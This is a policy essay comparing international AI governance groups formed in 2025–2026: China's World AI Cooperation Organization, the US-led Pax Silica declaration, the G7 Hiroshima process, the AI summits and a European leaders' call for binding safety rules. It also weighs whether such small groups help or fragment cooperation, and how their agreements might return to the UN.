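Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and a 13-point plan for AI governance (Carnegie, 2026) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned his audience, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That autumn, Xi Jinping promoted WAICO at an Asia-Pacific summit where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

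The 29 founding members that signed on 16 July 2026 include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement. Three days later the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said China was the first to ratify, Xinhua reported.

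WAICO's first 37 members have roughly 40% of the world's people, and more than two-fifths of those live in China. At a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some specialists dismissed WAICO as being for show, with no Western members and few African ones, although ten of the original 29 members were in fact African.

WAICO's founding agreement describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Any state may join. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that a Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, but gives no voting rule. The rule matters because any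 member could block a Chinese proposal if decisions required consensus, while the other members could outvote China if a majority were enough.

WAICO's priorities are to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards. Xi has promised training courses, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová calls WAICO mostly a container for things China already does with individual countries. That seems right so far, because the most useful Chinese help has been free models, which governments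 can download whether or not their countries are members.

Beijing presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. But Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 tells CEIAS that China favours the parts of the UN system in which only governments decide, and that WAICO will make state control of information look normal. WAICO can do this without replacing other forums, he argues, because officials who train together will carry the same ideas into the UN.

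### Pax Silica

Officials from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The declaration is not binding. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates soon joined, and India signed in February 2026 during the AI summit in Delhi. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said there that the signatories were refusing "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026).

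Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as reducing dependence on China, which refines most of the world's rare earths and restricted exports of them in 2025.

A summit in Washington in June 2026 brought the total to 24 signatories. The newcomers were Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

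In July the State Department offered three grants of between $1 million and $50 million each, at most $150 million in total, from a fund Congress had created for chip security. This is a small sum compared with the cost of a single advanced chip factory, which is well over $10 billion. The grants are for a system that would certify where chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs, beginning with a trial in Panama's ports. Several of the specialists Tanner and colleagues heard from wondered what else Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public plan.

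The June summit also produced a separate statement on AI, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Many Pax Silica members wanted a promise that they could keep using American models. They had reason to ask, because Washington had just made Anthropic switch off two of its models. A partnership against weaponised dependency is less attractive if the leading partner can cut the others off without notice, and Blablová thinks such episodes make China look like the steadier supplier.

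The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains poorly because it has no common chip policy, and that a divided Europe suits Washington. Europe does have leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to secure supplies and create business for European companies, but signing does not give the EU a common chip policy.

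Kazakhstan signed up to both groups, three weeks apart. This was easy because neither requires its members to stay out of the other. Membership doesn't always follow older alignments either. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS with China and Russia, but they chose the American initiative. More than 100 UN members are in neither group, even counting every EU country as part of Pax Silica.

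### The G7, the AI summits and the September coalition

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has worked on AI since 2023 through the Hiroshima process, a voluntary code for AI developers with a system for reporting how they follow it. G7 officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the G7's leaders did not mention the process when they met in Évian, France, in June. The leaders invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch, agreed that chatbots should suit the age of the children who use them, and discussed how to share information about AI incidents.

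The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The emphasis then moved towards investment, and the name changed from a "safety" summit at Bletchley to an "impact" summit in Delhi. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

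The Center on International Cooperation describes three levels at which governments were working on AI during the September 2026 Assembly: the US–China agreement, the UN's own processes, and coalitions of like-minded states. The clearest example of such a coalition is the group of more than 20 mostly European leaders who asked for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Their aim is the most ambitious of any of these groups, but they have the least control over frontier developers, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. Their best source of influence is the European market, where binding rules already apply.

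| Group | Rules | Money, chips or training | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | A founding treaty, but no rules for developers so far | Promised courses, regional centres and weather warnings | A stated aim, without details |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding declaration | Up to $150 million in grants, cooperation on chips and minerals | Mostly security of supply |
| G7 | Voluntary code and reporting | Little | Child protection, talks on sharing incident reports |
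| AI summits | Voluntary declarations and company promises | Investment announcements | Central in 2023 and 2024, less so since |
| Leaders' call of September 2026 | A request for binding rules | None | Its main purpose |

None of these groups can compel a developer to do anything.

### The case for small groups

Small groups agree more easily, partly because they have fewer members who might object. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, and one objection stops it. Seven governments will then all agree 87% of the time, 25 will do so 60% of the time, and 193 will do so 2% of the time. Real objections are less random than this, and the UN can often decide by majority. But the calculation helps explain why the UN's weapons talks, which need consensus among 128 parties, produced little over a long period.

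A group can also limit the subjects it covers instead of its membership. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) propose international cooperation on AI one domain at a time, without waiting for a comprehensive agreement. Governments that disagree about censorship could still agree on how to test software that reads X-rays.

Having several forums also allows them to try different approaches, which limits the damage if one fails. The G7 can find out whether companies will answer a detailed questionnaire about risk, while WAICO can find out whether short courses enable a country to test a model in its own language. Others can learn from these experiments only if someone publishes the results in a comparable form, and neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has announced an independent evaluation.

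The Bletchley summit, the best example of an experiment that spread, did some of the UN's work in advance. Governments there commissioned an international report on AI safety and chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Two years later the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, with a similar job and a wider remit. Specialists at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noticed that the panel's report identifies many of the same risks as the earlier one, and the same gaps in measuring them.

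### How rival groups could do harm

Technical standards are the most practical worry. Some of the specialists thought China and the United States might split over standards for AI agents. Suppose a shipping company's agent has to prove its identity before a port's computers will accept its bookings. If American and Chinese agents use incompatible forms of identification, the port must pay for two systems or turn away customers whose agents use the other one. Safety would suffer too, because a warning that an agent had been hijacked might reach only the ports that used the same system.

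The history of mobile phones suggests that such a split isn't inevitable. China promoted its own standard for third-generation networks, which hardly anyone else adopted. For 5G, companies and standards bodies from China, Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India worked in a single partnership. It finished its first full standard in 2018, the same year Washington temporarily cut the Chinese manufacturer ZTE off from its American suppliers. The companies cooperated anyway because a phone that works everywhere sells better. Companies have a similar interest in AI agents that work everywhere, but much less in a common safety test that might delay a product.

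Another danger is that governments will choose whichever group demands least of them. The two big groups currently differ little on this. WAICO stresses each state's sovereignty and the American-led AI statement discourages strict regulation, so a minister who wants to avoid regulating AI can cite either. Competition for members also gives China and the United States a reason to keep membership undemanding. If WAICO began to require safety tests, for example, some of its members might move closer to the United States. Blablová nevertheless sees a possible benefit if WAICO leads Chinese developers to test their models more thoroughly. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, so this would make users in many countries safer.

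The most serious objection is that rival groups could turn a dispute over AI into one between blocs. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese analysis that already describes two paths, an open and inclusive one led by Beijing and an American one built on export controls. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) warns that export controls and technological blockades are leaving less room for cooperation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and their complaint matches Chinese policy. Their description is still fair, but it should include China's own restrictions on rare earths.

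Blocs would also weaken one way of enforcing a limit on AI, in which other countries threaten to withhold goods such as Dutch machines and Chilean minerals from whichever great power cheats. Countries can't make that threat convincingly once they have joined one side's supply chain. If the Netherlands were in the American bloc, its threat to punish China would look like American policy, and a threat to punish the United States would be hard to believe.

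Supporters of Pax Silica can rightly answer that dependence on China is dangerous in itself, because Beijing could stop mineral exports during a crisis over Taiwan and force others to give way. A second supplier would weaken that pressure. But if each side could do without the other, a break between them would also do less damage, and fear of that damage is one of the things that now discourage war.

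The United States and its allies formed an earlier technology bloc in 1949, when they began coordinating export controls against the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. CoCom kept some advanced equipment from Soviet factories, but some sales evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale came to light only years later. After the Cold War, governments replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus. Including Russia made the arrangement fairer, but it has become much less useful since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and began blocking many updates to its control lists. The United States and several allies have introduced matching controls on chip-making tools outside the arrangement.

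### Whether a stronger UN would have prevented them

Pax Silica would probably exist even if the UN were flourishing. The UN has never distributed chips or organised one group of countries to rely less on another, and China could veto any Security Council attempt to do either. CoCom began when the UN was four years old. The Security Council was often deadlocked by then too, but the rivalry between Washington and Moscow caused both the deadlock and CoCom. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing is the most likely cause of Pax Silica.

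WAICO is harder to judge. Li proposed it a month before the Assembly settled the details of its panel and Dialogue, so China was not reacting to the UN's failure to create a forum. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, justifies WAICO by saying that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries have too little say. The second point is true, but adding another organisation hardly reduces fragmentation. China also gains things from WAICO that a healthy UN would not provide, including the headquarters and, as Blablová puts it, a standing constituency for its positions at the UN.

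Most governments want help building AI capacity, and the UN has little money to provide it, which makes WAICO more attractive. If a UN fund had paid for computing power and training, fewer countries might have needed China's help, though China would still have founded WAICO.

### Taking agreements back to the UN

Trade provides an encouraging precedent. In December 1996, 29 governments agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and telecommunications equipment from every member of the World Trade Organization. The deal took effect only after enough other governments had joined to cover about 90% of world trade in those goods. China joined in 2003. A similar threshold could reassure governments that fear being the only ones to accept limits on frontier AI. An agreement that took effect only when its members hosted 90% of the world's known AI computing power would need both the United States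 and China.

A country that cuts its own tariffs usually gains cheaper imports whatever others do, but one that slows its own AI developers may fall behind. A threshold removes the fear of going first, but members would still need a way to detect cheating afterwards. Small-group deals have also become harder to make at the World Trade Organization. In 2024 India was able to block the WTO from adding an investment agreement that more than 120 members supported, because the addition required consensus.

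International rules on cybercrime changed when they moved to the UN. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened a cybercrime treaty for signature in 2001, and countries including the United States and Japan later joined. Russia refused to join and in 2019 persuaded the General Assembly to start work on a global treaty. The treaty the Assembly adopted in December 2024 borrowed many of the older one's crimes and police powers, but human rights groups complain that its safeguards are weaker. An AI agreement brought to the Assembly is likely to change in a similar way, and WAICO's members would have 38 votes in that negotiation.

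Some links between the groups already exist. FDDI's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* describes a network of nearly 30 institutions in 19 countries, launched in Geneva, that includes centres in China, Brazil and Kenya as well as Germany and India. The UN's telecommunications agency has also started a commission on AI in which the leaders of Kazakhstan, Togo and Singapore sit with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Both are meant to spread AI rather than restrain it. They could still help a shared definition of an AI incident spread from one group to another, and the next UN Dialogue has to produce some agreed wording.

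Pax Silica's customs project might eventually help verify limits on frontier AI more than its designers intend. An agency checking those limits would need to know where the most advanced chips were, and a system that certifies their origin and tracks their shipment would hold part of that information. But China would have to trust the records and be able to inspect them, so the United States would have to give China access to a system it is building to reduce its dependence on China.
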